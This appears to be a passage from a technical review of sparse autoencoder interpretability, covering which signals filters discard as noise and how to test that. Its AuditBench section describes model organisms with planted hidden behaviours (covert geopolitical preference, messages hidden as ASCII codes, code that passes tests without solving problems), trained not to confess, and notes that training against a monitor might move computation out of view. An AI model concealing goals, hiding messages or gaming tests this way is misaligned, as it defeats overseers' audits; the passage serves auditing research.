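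The procedure could have dropped a latent for submarines because it ranked 151st or because nobody had labelled it. It scores latents only by their labels, so it can't show whether this happened. Another result suggests that the filters were not the main obstacle, at least for the submarine models. With the same dictionary and label rule, all five of these models exceeded the noise floor when the prompts covered military topics without mentioning submarines. The relevant latents may not have been active enough on general-knowledge prompts. An auditor would have to know the topic in advance to choose better prompts, and for Italian food even prompts on the topic helped little.

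*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tests auditors against more worrying behaviours. It uses 56 model organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. All of them received extra training not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model by chatting with it, usually with one additional tool, and makes 16 attempts per tool.

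The SAE tool shows the agent the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 fixed prompts, after two filters. A language model first discards latents it judges low-level or syntactic. It then scores how well the remaining latents at each token fit a common theme, and the tool drops every token that scores below 0.4. The team considers tokens without a common theme likely to be noise.

The team chose the cutoff of 0.4 by trying 11 values on 12 models whose behaviours they knew. Lower cutoffs let through too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens. Such testing is a better way to set a filter than intuition because it measures whether the remaining latents point to the right behaviour. But the team had already applied its filter for low-level latents in every trial, so the trials can't show what that filter removed. One planted behaviour makes the model drastically more peppy as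 a conversation goes on, and another hides messages as ASCII codes in synthetic data. A latent for exclamation marks or strings of numbers would be a useful clue to these behaviours, but it might well count as low-level, and it is unknown whether the filter discarded any such latent.

The SAE tool helped little overall. It did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1, but other tools led to 14 or 15 successes. Another model's planted behaviour was to write code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool showed latents about the input and output formats of programming competitions. This evidence had survived both filters, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

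False leads caused failures too. When the team steered the models towards honesty, this often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent spent its time investigating. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% without any tool to 22.3%. A missed behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show that a filter was at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues have most of what they would need to test that directly by running the same agent on the same models with each filter switched off.

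Such a test would not rule out the possibility that training a model against a monitor could move the relevant computation to places the monitor doesn't cover. The models in *AuditBench* learned only to avoid revealing their behaviour in what they write, so their results provide little evidence about this risk.

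## Tests for calling a signal noise

In most of the seven cases, researchers excluded a signal first and tested it later. Their tests check something narrower than whether the signal is noise, such as whether a latent forms again after retraining or whether the model's loss depends on a particular value. Two signals can give the same result on one test even when one should be kept and the other discarded.

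### Removing the signal and retraining

Researchers can test whether a signal makes a group of latents form by removing the signal from the activations and training a new dictionary. Sun and colleagues found that few dense latents formed after they removed the dense directions, which counts against the idea that training alone produces dense latents.

If latents change when a signal is removed, that doesn't show they represented the signal, because dead latents can change too. In AlphaFold3, removing the average activation revived most dead latents, which had not represented the average or anything else. When Delisle and Tan remove the first principal component (PC1) from what the dictionary has to reconstruct, the latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 also disappear. Those latents do represent PC1, but in a way that differs from one training run to the next.

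### Checking whether a unit recurs

A latent that reappears when training starts from a different random seed has some cause other than chance, but that cause can be the training method. This was probably true of the ultra-rare latents of 2023, which shared a direction across seeds but apparently represented nothing. Some latents that don't reappear, such as the PC1 latents, still help to describe a real signal.

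The recurrence rate also depends on how researchers choose the latents. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 latents by their effect on the loss at all positions, 5.5% of the top 50 recurred. With the same dictionaries, the figure rose to 70% when they excluded the first position from the loss.

Comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span avoids the problem of arbitrary directions, but large subspaces overlap by chance. Delisle and Tan scored the overlap from 0 to 1 for the latents most aligned with PC1. GPT-2 had 455 of these latents, with an average score of 0.68. Random subspaces of that size would score 0.59, because 455 directions span much of a 768-dimensional space. The 141 latents in Qwen-2.5-7B scored only 0.36, but random subspaces would score 0.04, so Qwen's result is stronger evidence of a shared subspace.

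### Ablation and its replacement value

Only an intervention in the model can show whether the model uses a signal, and each result applies only to the replacement value tested. In the small DINOv2, setting the registers to zero harmed classification, while replacing them with their average barely affected it. Either experiment can be called "ablation", so the word alone doesn't identify the replacement value.

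An ablation that does no harm can also mislead researchers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, discusses overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply a name the model needs. Removing only one doesn't change the answer, so each head looks like noise when tested alone, but removing both makes the answer wrong. Before calling a component noise, researchers should therefore also test removing it together with its likely substitutes.

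The opposite error occurs when latents cancel each other. Removing GPT-2's top 50 latents one at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to 4.83. Removing the 455 latents most aligned with PC1 all at once, including nearly all of those 50, raised it by only 2.39. The single ablations left large components uncancelled, so they overstated how much the model depends on each latent.

### Freezing or restoring a pathway

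Repeating an ablation with one pathway frozen tests whether a signal acts through that pathway. Sun and colleagues froze the normalization factor to explain how one pair of dense latents affects the model's confidence. However, the frozen factor comes from the intact run, and the model might never combine it with the edited activation in normal operation. Freezing can also hide a mechanism if researchers do it by default, as they do with attention in attribution graphs.

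In a related test, Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part of one early feed-forward block's output, then reset PC1 to its original value in the middle layer. In Pythia-6.9B, removal raised the loss from 2.97 to 3.21, and restoring PC1 brought it back to 3.03. In Llama-3.1-8B, removal raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, and restoring PC1 only lowered it to 10.82. Most of the harm in Llama had therefore spread to other directions before the middle layer, so ablating PC1 only in the middle layer would miss its role in earlier layers.

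### Whether the signal varies with content

A signal that is the same in every text can't explain why the model treats two texts differently, but the model may still need it. Attention sinks are the clearest example. A signal can also vary with the input without the model using that variation, as the registers in the small DINOv2 model do in classification.

A change in the set of active latents is hard to interpret, because a concept may still be present when one of its latents switches off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active at a noun with and without adjectives in front of it. Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the sets changed far more than people's judgments of the concepts would suggest. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect "yellow" to add latents and leave the others active. In a TopK dictionary,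 however, some latents have to switch off, because once K are active, each new one displaces another.

### Changing the architecture

If a model trained with a different design performs as well without the signal, the capability doesn't require it. Vision transformers with registers passed this test, as did language models with gated attention. The result is weak evidence about a finished model, which may have learned to depend on the signal. It also covers only the abilities researchers measured, and an average can hide losses, as it did when Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without its sink.

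### Random networks as a null model

In a 2009 study, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. They had run so many statistical tests, without correcting for the number of tests, that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for neural networks by running the whole interpretability method on a network with random weights and seeing what still looks meaningful.

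In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. One version had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and another was randomized the same way but kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

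A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, and the team measured how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated the latents. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random networks' scores differed more in small models.

A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors, so a latent can respond to that word and get an accurate description. This doesn't make the latents of trained models noise. To distinguish the two kinds of latent, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens behind each latent's strongest activations. The entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. A high description score shows that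 a latent has a consistent trigger, but researchers need the comparison with a random network to tell whether the trigger reflects anything the model learned.

A test can also randomize the SAE's dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with three baselines. The first two kept either the encoder or the decoder directions fixed at random values, and the third let the decoder directions move only a little from their starting points. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. The third baseline is less random than it sounds, though, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points. A direction of length one could therefore still have a learned component as large as 0.6.

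In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 92% of the variance after training but only about 4% in three untrained copies, so its dominance comes from training. That alone doesn't show that PC1 is useful, since training can also produce dead neurons.

Other null models isolate other sources of a signal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomizing a single block, rotating the activations at random, or using a partly trained model. Heap and colleagues kept the word embeddings and randomized everything else, which shows what a method can find in the embeddings alone.

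### Whether benchmarks can settle the question

Researchers often defend a filter or a penalty by showing that the resulting dictionary scores better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested whether scores from SAEBench, the most common evaluation suite, are reliable enough for such comparisons. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, so any difference between runs had to be noise.

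| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers using five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Classifiers using one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether removing a few latents harms the classifier for one category but spares those for related categories. With 50 latents removed, the scores of two dictionaries would have to differ by almost as much as the average score for a single comparison to be meaningful. With 500 removed, the score fell during training while the dictionaries were still improving. A related score for removing bias from classifiers also fell as the dictionaries improved, and Chanin recommends against using either score.

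A harder test used four similar dictionary designs, each trained from three seeds. On nine of the 34 scores, the best design was different for each seed. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction.

Reconstruction error also varied least during training, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing, as PC1 shows. Chanin also used artificial data with known features to check for this, but couldn't check autointerpretability this way because it needs real text. A small gain in the autointerpretability score is therefore weak evidence for removing dense latents, even when the gain exceeds the noise.

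### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a criterion that doesn't treat sparsity as a goal in itself. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one that describes the activations in the fewest bits. An upper limit for one token is roughly

DL ≈ L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits per value and D is the size of the dictionary. The logarithm is the cost of saying which latent is active. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, though the dictionary loses 7% of the variance.

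The formula also penalizes extreme sparsity. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text would use only one active latent per text, but identifying that latent would take about 1,999 bits. The paper gives the total as 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies by B where its formula adds B. The correct total is 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary dictionary requires, even before counting the bits required to describe the dictionary itself.

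A more exact version accounts for how often each latent is active, and it bears on the dispute over the frequency penalty. Recording whether a latent with activation density p is active takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. A latent active on 40% of tokens then takes 0.97 bits plus 0.4 × 7 bits for its values, or 3.8 bits per token. Four latents that split the same signal, each active on a different 10% of tokens, take 4.7 bits in total. The single dense latent therefore has the shorter description unless splitting improves the reconstruction, even though Google DeepMind's penalty is lower for the split.

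Ayonrinde and colleagues add that people should be able to understand each latent separately. The latents that rebuild PC1 fail this requirement because each has a large component that makes sense only together with the other latents.

Description length doesn't show whether the model uses a signal. The first token's vector is nearly constant, so it takes very few bits to describe, but deleting it can disable the model.

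### The seven cases compared

In the last column, "method" means that the analysis produces the signal, "design" means that an incidental architectural choice produces it, and "scale" means that the signal is large enough to obscure other measurements. A dash marks a test that doesn't apply or has no clear result.

| Signal | Retraining without it | Recurrence | Ablation | Varies with content | Changed model design | Kind of artifact |
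|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimensions | — | — | Harmful in most models | Partly, with word frequency | A learned gate largely replaces them | Design, scale |
| Sink at the first token | — | — | Harmful if deleted | The vector hardly, the attention to it does | A gate largely replaces it | Design, scale |
| High-norm patches | — | — | Harmful if deleted, harmless if moved | Yes, but classification hardly needs it | Registers replace them | Design, scale |
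| PC1 | Its latents disappear | Its latents mostly don't recur | Harmful, but not always with a position average | Little | Registers shrink it in vision models | Scale; its latents: method |
| Dense latents | Few form again | The subspace recurs, single latents don't | Some affect confidence through normalization | Yes | — | None for some, unclear for others |
| Units that never fire | Removing the average revives most latents | Ultra-rare latents share a direction | No effect on the sampled texts | Not in the sample | A new optimizer prevents dead neurons | Method, unless the trigger is rare |
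| Reconstruction error | A second dictionary explains under half | — | Restoring it helps the model | Yes | — | None for missing features, unclear for the rest |

The rows for PC1 and dense latents show why one test is not enough to call a signal noise. The model uses PC1, but the latents assigned to it are largely arbitrary in the affected dictionaries. A researcher who checked only whether latents recur across training runs would discard a signal the model uses, while relying only on ablation would mean studying latents that another run would replace. The same may be true of the dense subspace as a whole. Researchers therefore need to test the signal in the model separately from the unit that represents it.

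### What to report about a filter

A reader can judge an exclusion if the paper states the exact threshold, the share of tokens, variance or latents it removes, how removing the signal changes the model's loss, and the main result with and without the filter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting the result's uncertainty and a comparison with a null model.

The norm filter in *Qwen-Scope* shows why both results matter. Delisle and Tan approximated its unpublished threshold as ten times the median norm and tested it on a dictionary for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 23% on all tokens and 33% on the tokens that passed, so the filter seems to make the dictionary look worse. Outside the first principal component (PC1), however, FVU fell from 2,077% to 34%.

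Delisle and Tan trained their own GPT-2 dictionaries with a similar filter and published enough to work out a full report:

- **Threshold.** The filter drops an activation from training if its distance from the average activation is more than ten times the median distance.
- **Tokens removed.** About 1.4% of tokens have such large norms, or roughly one per passage.
- **Variance removed.** The standard dictionary's error equals 0.43% of the variance over all tokens but 9.4% of the variance over the tokens that pass. About 99% of the squared error falls on the tokens that pass, so they hold about 0.43/9.4, or 5%, of the variance. The filter removes the other 95%.
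- **Effect on the model.** The main signal at the dropped tokens is PC1. Replacing it with its overall average in the model raises the loss from 3.93 to 4.73. Replacing it with the average for each position leaves the loss at 3.93, the pattern also seen in Llama-3.1-8B.

The results with and without the filter are as follows.

| Measure | Standard dictionary | Filtered dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Error outside PC1, tokens that pass | 13.6% | 13.4% |
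| Error outside PC1, all tokens | 13.7% | 7,687% |
| Model's loss with reconstructions at every token | 4.11 | 5.32 |

The filter makes almost no difference to descriptions of ordinary tokens in GPT-2. When researchers replace activations in the running model, however, the filter is safe only if they keep the original vectors at the dropped tokens. The report does not give the loss under that rule, which would show directly whether the filtered dictionary is good enough for such experiments.

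How much the missing coverage matters depends on how the latents are used. *Qwen-Scope* compares benchmarks by the latents active at the last token of each example, so a filter that mostly affects first tokens should do little harm. An average over a whole text would include the first token, so the analysis should also exclude that token or report the average with and without it.
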